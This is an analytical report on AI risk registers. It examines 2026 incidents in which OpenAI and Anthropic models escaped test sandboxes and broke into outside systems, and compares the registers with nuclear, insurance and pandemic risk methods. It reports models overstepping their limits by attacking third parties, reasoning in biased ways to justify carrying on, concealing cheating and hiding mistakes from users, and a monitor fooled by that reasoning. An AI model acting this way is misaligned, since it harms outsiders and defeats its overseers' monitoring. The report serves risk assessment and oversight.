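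OpenAI deserves some credit for listing the risk. But most of its loss-of-control tiers were still exploratory and it had not assigned any model to them, so the framework had no rating that the incident could show to be too low.

The framework does include the safeguard that failed. OpenAI wrote that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default, but it listed this under "insider threats", next to background checks on staff. The loss-of-control entry does not link that risk to the sandboxes. A register like SaferAI's would have required the entry to include a key control indicator, such as how often a model gets out of a sandbox when testers ask it to try.

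OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company still described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, also left a gap. It requires safeguards during development only for models at its Critical level, so a less capable model could go through internal tests with weaker protection without breaking the rule.

OpenAI had better safeguards that it had not extended to the tests in question. Its customers' versions of the models run with standing instructions, filters and automatic reviews of risky actions, and it already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic had a similar gap, since its filters did not cover its contractor platforms.

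### Anthropic's pathways pointed inwards

Anthropic's February definition of sabotage covered only tampering inside the organisation where a model works, but the victims of the 2026 incidents were unrelated outsiders. Self-exfiltration is the closest of the eight pathways to these incidents, though none of the models copied itself elsewhere.

Anthropic wrote that the pathways were "sufficiently representative" of the catastrophic risks it wanted to address, and didn't claim that the list was complete. Breaking into a few companies with weak passwords is also far from a catastrophe. The missing entry therefore justifies only mild criticism of the list, and the incidents are better evidence about the safeguards.

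In February, Anthropic was reasonably confident that it would detect a model that took many actions strongly suggestive of sabotage. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one the model scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic did not notice any of the incidents until it went looking in July, about six months after the January incident and three months after the earliest of the other three.

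This doesn't quite contradict the February claim. Scanning for targets is normal behaviour in a hacking exercise, so a monitor might not have treated it as a sign of sabotage. Anthropic had also disclosed that its automatic monitors didn't cover every internal use or any external deployment, and that it hadn't tested the monitors end to end. A careful reader would have known there were gaps, but not that tests run with outside partners were among the most important.

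The February report based its low sabotage rating partly on Opus 4.6's good behaviour in tests, but in January an early version of that model had broken into outside systems during a test. The incident was in Anthropic's own records, but the company didn't know about it when it rated the risk. The early version may have behaved differently from the released one, and Anthropic hasn't yet studied the incident in depth.

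By August, Anthropic had renamed the threat "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and added sections on sandboxing and monitoring in training and tests, which aren't in the February report's contents list. The new name fits the incidents better. However, the August report excludes honest mistakes, so whether the incidents count towards the risk depends on why the models behaved as they did.

### Anthropic's change of explanation

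As of 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning often repeated this. If that explains their behavior, much of what happened was an honest mistake.

Anthropic later withdrew part of this account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

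Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered information, and the results are the best evidence on whether the model made an honest mistake. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but attacked at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an honest mistake fully explained the attacks, the weaker evidence should have made more difference.

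Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been offline, so the setup error still mattered. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back. A first explanation written within days of an incident is often wrong. A register should mark it as provisional, because a setup error calls for a different treatment plan than a reckless model does.

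### What the tests before release had missed

Anthropic says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. This may be because break-ins were rare. In the first search, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A developer that picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in.

But the behaviour was not rare in the right circumstances. When Anthropic simulated the situation, with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems. Even so, they suggest that to find this behaviour, the developer needed to think of an unusual situation rather than repeat its ordinary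 tests many more times.

### Lessons and repairs

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it knew about the incident, so the monitors should catch that attack. The result doesn't show how well they would detect a different one. Fortune (2026) also reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

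Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about coverage. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. Its work on monitoring and containment in the spring had missed tests, especially those run by outside partners. It has since:

- built a filter that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person;
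- asked partners to check before each test that the environment is offline;
- asked them to confirm that every task has a solution, and to tell the model what is out of bounds.

When Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had studied in depth, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The same biased reasoning therefore led the model to attack and disabled a safeguard against the attack. A register could easily overlook this kind of shared cause of failure.

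### What the public learns

The public would not have learned about these events quickly from either company's regular documents. OpenAI reported its part in the Hugging Face attack within days, but it had known since the spring that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the wiki episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, says OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software.

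On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Employees can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. The company can publish before it fully understands the cause. More complex cases that involve third parties, as the Hugging Face attack did, go into a separate category.

OpenAI released six reports with the scheme. In one case, an unreleased model during training passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. In others, models hid mistakes from users or left instructions for future versions of themselves. The oldest case dated from October 2025.

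These reports are useful for listing risks in a register because they describe precursors that a developer might not have thought of. They are much less useful for rating those risks. Six reports chosen from ten cases would mean something very different from six chosen from 10,000, and OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs or reflect the full range or severity of cases.

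The scheme is also voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. He would prefer to expand the laws. At a minimum, OpenAI could publish the number of cases its teams investigate each quarter, so that outsiders could compare the cases it discloses with the total without seeing any details.

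Members of Congress ran into similar limits when they questioned Anthropic. Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, led a letter to the company on 10 August and received a reply two weeks later. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had withheld the logs and failed to fully answer most of the questions. Among those he listed were:

- how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic had told anyone;
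- which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach;
- what period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones;
- whether anyone had warned the company of such an incident beforehand;
- when staff must report an incident to senior managers, affected parties and the government.

Anthropic's later assessment answered one of these by reporting a fourth incident. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

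The first question is the most important for tail risks. A count of every time a model left its container, including harmless cases, would be a key risk indicator that Anthropic could track from one report to the next. Some details, particularly the list of reachable systems, might help an attacker, but a yearly total would not.

The incidents do appear in one other list of risks, Anthropic's filing for its stock market flotation. Anthropic tells investors there that four of its models had hacked into outside systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. The filing has to cover harm to the company, so it describes the possible damage to Anthropic's reputation and finances.

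### Why a low rating can survive

None of these events was a catastrophe, so they don't refute a low rating for catastrophic risk. Anthropic raised its own rating only from "very low" to "low" in August. In October, METR published an outside *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questions the methods but agrees that the risk is low. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent check of the incidents.

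The incidents are better evidence about individual steps in a threat model. Suppose a developer thought in January that there was a 1% chance per year of a model getting out of a test and attacking outsiders, a 10% chance that nobody would stop it for several days, and a one in 100,000 chance of everything else a catastrophe needs. The combined probability is one in 100 million per year. After the summer, the developer might raise the first figure to nearly 100% and the second to 50%. The combined probability would then be about one in 200,000 per year, which is about 500 times higher but could still count as "very low".

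These figures are invented, and the real change could be much smaller. The models were doing hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, which made an attack far more likely than in ordinary use. Both companies have also improved their defences since then. But a rating in words could easily fail to show a change of this size.

### Hindsight

"Loss of control" fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would also have fitted a model that refused to shut down, copied itself to a rival's server or stole money. A category this broad will match most serious accidents with AI agents, whether or not the people who wrote it foresaw them.

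The opposite mistake is to demand too much detail. No developer could have predicted that a test's fictional company would share its name with a real one, and a critic who expects such detail can call any incident unlisted. Anthropic's eight pathways are easier to prove incomplete than OpenAI's four headings because they are more specific. Penalising Anthropic for this would encourage developers to write vaguer lists.

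A blind comparison would reduce both problems. Readers could match ten short descriptions of accidents, five real and five invented, to the risks in the documents from before the incidents, without being told which accidents were real. They would need to be people who hadn't followed the news. If "loss of control" matched nine of the ten, its match with the Hugging Face attack would mean very little.

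An entry can also be judged by whether it would have led anyone to check the safeguard that failed. OpenAI's probably would not have, because it didn't connect loss of control with the sandboxes used in tests. Anthropic's February report came closer by admitting that its monitors had gaps, but it didn't list them. These judgments would depend less on hindsight if developers named the expected precursors in advance, with a probability for each, so that outsiders could score the forecasts later.

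## How other fields register and estimate rare disasters

Governments, nuclear engineers and insurers have spent decades estimating the risk of disasters that had rarely or never happened, and some of those disasters have since occurred. Their methods and mistakes can help AI developers fill in the same fields in their own risk registers.

### The reasonable worst case

The British government keeps a classified assessment of emergencies the country might face, and since 2008 it has also published a public version, the National Risk Register. Each risk has a scenario called the "reasonable worst case". According to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1*, officials choose a challenging version of the emergency after excluding highly implausible ones. This gives planners a definite scenario to prepare for, but it leaves out the most extreme versions before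 anyone has estimated their probability.

Before Covid-19, the assessments included only two such scenarios for human infectious disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, compares them.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | New infectious disease: deaths | New infectious disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
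| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

The public figures were similar. The 2015 register estimated that a new disease could cause about 2,000 infections and 100 deaths, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*. The 2016 classified assessment, the latest when the 2017 edition came out, estimated at most 1,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed well over 200,000 people in the UK, more than 200 times that maximum.

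Officials had listed roughly the right disease but greatly underestimated how widely it would spread. The 2019 entry, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes a new respiratory coronavirus and mentions the global SARS outbreak of 2003. The 2014 entry, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assumed a fatality rate of up to 10%, based on SARS, and only 2,000 casualties. Covid-19 killed a much smaller share of those it infected, but it infected tens of millions of people in the UK.

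An expert advisory committee had called an outbreak of this kind "likely", but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department still based the scenario on SARS alone, and the entry gave a precise-looking death toll. A range from 200 to several hundred thousand deaths would have been much more accurate, though it would have looked less professional.

The two scenarios were not comparable either. The influenza figure was an inherent risk, estimated without countermeasures, while the 2019 figure for a new disease was a residual risk, estimated on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. A reader would have thought influenza about 4,000 times deadlier (820,000 ÷ 200), when part of the difference came from a safeguard that had never been tested in a pandemic.

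From 2008 to 2019, the assessments repeatedly cited another safeguard, a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim plans from two health agencies, so it is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed. Anthropic's filter gap was a similar failure.

The Inquiry found five main flaws in British risk assessment:

- Officials relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
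- They planned to cope with mass illness rather than to prevent it.
- They paid too little attention to how one emergency can cause others, including through the government's own response.
- They overlooked long-term risks and people who were already vulnerable because of poor health or poverty.
- Their assessments had too little connection to their plans, so they neglected things like testing and isolation.

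"The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024). The Inquiry rejects the defence that Covid-19 was a "black swan", a disaster nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because the related diseases SARS and MERS had already shown the danger from coronaviruses. The criticism is fair, though easier to make in hindsight. Experts across the West had agreed that influenza was the greatest threat, and the Inquiry thinks it still is, but the UK had no plan for a different pandemic.

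Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity makes it hard to write several scenarios for every risk in a long register, but less hard for the few worst. Writing three scenarios instead of one for each of the five most dangerous risks would add only ten scenarios.

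The Inquiry also says planners should give likelihood less weight, because it is hard to estimate and because even unlikely disasters need plans. This is good advice for AI when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but developers still need a rough idea of likelihood to decide which of several terrible outcomes to prioritize.

### What the British register changed

The UK government's classified risk assessment has included more general pandemic scenarios since 2022. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", a 5% to 25% chance within five years and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. In June, UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) assessed threats to health in more detail.

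The basic method has changed less. The 2026 register still uses reasonable worst cases that leave out highly unlikely extremes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* had recommended a wider range of scenarios in place of single ones. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Inquiry also wanted teams of outside experts to ask "what if" questions. Panels that include people from industry, charities and universities now review the risks, though reviewing an existing list is easier than identifying risks that are missing from it.

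AI fits awkwardly in the register. The government counts it as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses such risks with a separate method. It also considers how AI could worsen sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. Treating AI as a chronic risk suits slow effects on jobs or public trust. But if an AI model escaped its developer's control and caused a disaster in a day, planners would face a sudden emergency after assessing AI mainly as a gradual risk.

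AI developers could repeat the British mistake if they write only one scenario for each risk under the EU Code of Practice. For example, safeguards based on a scenario in which a lone attacker needs months of help might do little against an organised group that needs help for only one afternoon.

### Event trees and fault trees

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so engineers estimate the probabilities of the steps that would lead to one. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with a trigger, such as a power cut, and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard might hold or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. If either of two causes is enough to produce the failure, its probability is roughly the sum of theirs, and if both are needed and they are independent,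 it is the product.

Suppose a power station needs electricity to cool its reactor, and has two backup generators and some batteries. Each generator has a 1% chance of not starting and a 1% chance of running out of fuel, so it fails about 2% of the time. Both fail about 0.04% of the time (2% × 2%), or one time in 2,500. This calculation is a small fault tree, and its result goes into the second row of the event tree.

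| Step | Chance of this step | Chance per year of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 1 in 10 per year | 1 in 10 |
| Both generators fail | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Nobody restores power before the batteries run out | 1 in 10 | 1 in 250,000 |

Suppose that once in 1,000 years, on average, a flood cuts off the outside power and ruins the generators and batteries at the same time. The true risk is then about one in 1,000 per year. If the engineers did not think of floods, this is roughly 250 times their estimate, even though every number in the table is correct.

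The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined two American reactors and estimated that each had about a one-in-20,000 chance of a core meltdown per year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

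Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and human error contributed a lot to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The team's trees were therefore more useful for identifying sources of risk than for estimating how large the risk was.

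The accident at Fukushima in Japan showed that a single event can disable several backup systems when they are not independent. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the emergency generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's design allowed for knocked out all but one of the generators, along with many of the batteries and electrical panels. Three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres there, but doubted the result and did not raise its defences in time.

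Experience since 1975 suggests that one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was too low an estimate for the world as a whole. By 2011, commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At that rate there should have been about 0.7 meltdown accidents, but there were three, counting Chernobyl and treating Fukushima as one. The chance of three or more would have been about 3%. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

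### Trees for AI risks

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain how developers could adapt these methods. Their review, from SaferAI, found that public work on AI risk was still fragmented. Most published estimates measured only what a model can do, which is one input to a risk estimate. Published scenarios tended to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks, and usually did not trace the whole path from the model to the harm. Attempts to quantify risk tended to overlook how the steps on that path depend on each other. An estimate with a probability, a stated harm and an uncertainty range would need the capability measurements, the full path and the dependencies between steps.

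Some invented figures for an AI-assisted attack show how wide such a range could be.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try each year | 5 | 50 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 30% |
| Chance that a group with the model's full help succeeds | 0.01% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 1 in 200,000 years | About 1 in 7 years |

The high result is 30,000 times the low one. The three steps are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end, so analysts often use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each step, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If experts are 90% confident in each range, the values follow a bell curve around the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, and the steps are independent, then 90% of the results fall between about one attack in 25,000 years and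 one in 50 years.

That range is narrower, but the steps are probably not independent. A more capable model might both attract more attackers and give each of them more help, so high values would tend to occur together and widen the range again. The exercise is still useful for deciding what to study first. The third step has the widest range in the table, a factor of 100, so a developer that wanted a better estimate should start there.

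Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against some unacceptable events. For example, an engineer might require that no single broken part can cause a meltdown, however rarely that part breaks. AI developers can't easily give such guarantees about a model, because its inner workings come from training rather than a design that people can check. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

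Guarantees about a model's surroundings are easier to make than guarantees about the model itself. A computer with no network connection can't attack a company over the internet, whatever model it runs. But somebody has to confirm that there is no connection. Anthropic discovered that tests it had thought were offline were connected to the internet.

### Dark speculation

A tree includes only the triggers that somebody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new stories.

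The idea comes partly from American terrorism insurance, where insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In the 2024 exercise's scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It releases radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers. The questions that Carpenter and colleagues quote cover only losses, not the likelihood of such an attack.

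The proposal divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing stories moves events from the third group to the second, so underwriters can include them in an estimate. The expected loss is the sum, over all known events, of each event's frequency multiplied by its cost.

Suppose a developer's past incidents have cost an average of $100 million a year. Its writers then describe ten disasters, and underwriters give each a one-in-1,000 chance per year and a cost of $100 billion. Together, the disasters add $1 billion to the expected annual cost (10 × 1/1,000 × $100 billion), so the company's records would have shown only about 9% of the total. Both figures would still omit anything nobody had imagined.

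Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their mathematical model that the writers and underwriters should work independently. Independence also has practical advantages. Writers who had to defend a probability might drop their strangest ideas, which are the ones most likely to be missing from a register. Underwriters who had helped write a story might find it too convincing. Vivid details can make a disaster seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. For example, a bombing in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning is less likely than a bombing in some American city sometime that year.

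The exact scenario has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of the whole group of similar events. They also have to decide where one group ends and another begins, so that they don't count the same disaster twice.

Careful pricing can reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected risks. A frightening scenario might depend on six unlikely steps, and an underwriter who had to estimate the probability of each could arrive at a very low probability for the whole scenario.

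The evidence for the proposal is mainly theoretical, since Carpenter and colleagues argue for it with a mathematical model rather than a trial on AI risks. The nearest AI example they discuss, an exercise published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, covers only part of the process. Teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The exercise tested models now well out of date, and it measured the quality of the plans rather than the probability or cost of an attack.

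A real trial might show that underwriters are better at estimating costs than probabilities. They learn to price fire insurance by seeing how many houses burn down, but they would get no such feedback about AI catastrophes. Their main advantage might be that they don't work for the developer.

### What 272 experts estimated

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most senior expert.

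In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to misaligned models, but each expert estimated severity only for subjects they knew about. For each of these risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

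They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies add no new safeguards for AI. In the second, governments and companies take "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, no new safeguards | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
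| Dangerous abilities in AI models | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

Without new safeguards, the average chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with pragmatic measures, it was at least 5% for all of them.

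The confidence intervals show how precisely the study estimated the group's average, but they show little about how far the experts disagreed. An average of 21% could come from everybody answering 21%, or from half the group answering 2% and the other half 40%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes and differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. For a register of tail risks, that disagreement is at least as important as the average.

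The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different harms: a costly series of cyberattacks and a deadly pandemic could both qualify. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial minimum. Some of the high percentages may therefore mostly reflect expensive but survivable events, which the results do not separate from deadlier ones.

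The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. Some volunteered for the study, and people who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those used a much higher threshold for disaster, for example 800 million deaths, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the experts' pessimism.

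Readers also cannot add the 24 risks together, because the categories overlap. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous ability and as a weapons risk, and competition between developers could make either more likely. If each risk had a 5% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% (1 − 0.95^24), but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way.

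The study is most useful to developers as a check on which risks they list. Concentration of power ranked near the top, but neither Anthropic's February table nor OpenAI's framework gives it its own category. Anthropic does include an upset balance of power under automated research. The percentages are harder to compare with the companies' ratings. A 21% chance over five years, or about 4.6% a year, is not "low", but it covers every developer and user in the world rather than one company's models.

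### Why these methods are harder to use for AI

A nuclear engineer can estimate how often a diesel generator fails to start, because power stations have started generators many thousands of times. AI developers have few comparable records. They can test a filter on millions of messages, but those results become weaker evidence once they retrain the filter or use it with a different model, and they may have to start counting trials without a failure again.

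The speed of change affects every estimate, including experts' estimates. A nuclear reactor can run for 40 years with much the same design, while an AI model may have a more capable successor within months. The British government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious threats over only two, because the threats can change much more quickly. Even two years would be a long time for AI. The Delphi experts finished in November 2025, so they could not account for any of the break-ins of 2026.

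Attackers cause a different problem, because they respond to safeguards. Suppose a model has two channels, with filters that block 99% of attacks on one and 80% on the other. If attackers choose a channel at random, 10.5% of attacks get through. Once they learn which channel is weaker, they all use it, and 20% get through. Improving the better filter to 99.9% would then make no difference. A nuclear engineer can usually treat the probability on each branch as fixed, because natural hazards such as tsunamis do not respond to safeguards. A developer has to assume that attackers will find the weakest branch, and the model itself might do so if it recognises gaps in its monitoring.

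Terrorism insurers have the same problem with attackers. The Atlanta exercise avoids it by specifying the attack and estimating only its cost. AI developers could start the same way, since the cost of a specified disaster is easier to estimate than its probability. For instance, a developer could ask insurers to estimate the damage if its model helped criminals shut down a region's power for two weeks, and then work out how low the probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable.

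## Criteria for judging whether a register works

A risk register works if it lists the harms that matter, its ratings and descriptions of safeguards are accurate, and it changes decisions. Meeting one of these criteria is little evidence of meeting the others. For example, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had listed loss of control as a risk, and one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet, but the tests still resumed.

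An outsider can partly check a register's completeness by reading it, but checking its accuracy usually requires evidence from inside the company. Checking whether it changes decisions requires comparing it with what the company did.

### What the existing scorecards measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from SaferAI, is the most detailed grading of these documents. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on SaferAI's proposal for managing AI risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Tentative commitments such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones such as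 "we will".

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 51%, so most could improve a lot by copying their rivals. Copying would help least with risk analysis, where matching the best scores would earn a company only 28%.

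Four parts of the study matter most for tail risks.

| Subject | What the criteria ask for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown risks | A process for finding kinds of risk that are not yet on the list | No company above 10% |
| Risk tolerance | A limit that combines a probability with a stated harm | No company above 10% |
| Loss of control | Ways to show that a capable model won't cause harm | Median 6%; best 30%, for OpenAI |
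| New risks after release | Watching for new kinds of risk while people use the model | Nine of 12 at 10% or below; Meta did best |

These gaps are hard to see in the overall score. Unknown risks count for 20% of one group's score, or 5% of the total, so a framework with no process for finding them could still score 95%.

One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The study doesn't report how often the raters agreed before these revisions, so it is hard to know how much another team's scores would differ. Its tables are also slightly inconsistent, with Meta getting 27% for risk analysis in one and 30% in another. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means very little, but the gap between either of them and Cohere is large enough to take seriously.

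Some judgements are open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues found no measurable target for safeguards against misuse in any framework, but xAI's August 2025 framework set a numerical limit on how many restricted queries a model should answer. The raters may have counted this as a measure of the risk instead. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

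The scores go out of date quickly. The study rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Several of their scores are therefore probably too old to rely on.

Repeated scoring is still a good way to notice when a company weakens a promise. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. One version of Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research gave doubling the pace of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the next left the figure out. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

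The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses a different method. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence included public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

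| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The two rankings are similar, but this is weak confirmation because the index takes its safety framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

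The averages can also be hard to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic's framework got a C+. By the following summer its grade had risen to a B−, although Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause in the meantime. One reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Perhaps the reviewers gave more weight to the new risk reports, but outsiders can't tell without the individual grades.

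Both scorecards mostly grade what companies write. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is effective, so a company can score well for setting thresholds that are too high to catch any risks. They point out that xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute counts some test results and known incidents, but it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

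The institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack or the gap in Anthropic's filters. Models from the two companies with the highest grades later turned out to have broken into other organisations' systems. That doesn't show the ranking was wrong, since companies with lower grades may not have searched their records for similar break-ins.

### Seven criteria

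A better test asks for evidence that something happened, rather than for a promise.

| Criterion | Evidence of a pass | Evidence of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of rare and unlisted harms | A list of rejected risks with reasons; a separate list from an outside team | Only familiar categories, with no record of a search |
| Ratings that could be proved wrong | A probability range, or a named event that would force a higher rating | Undefined words such as "low" |
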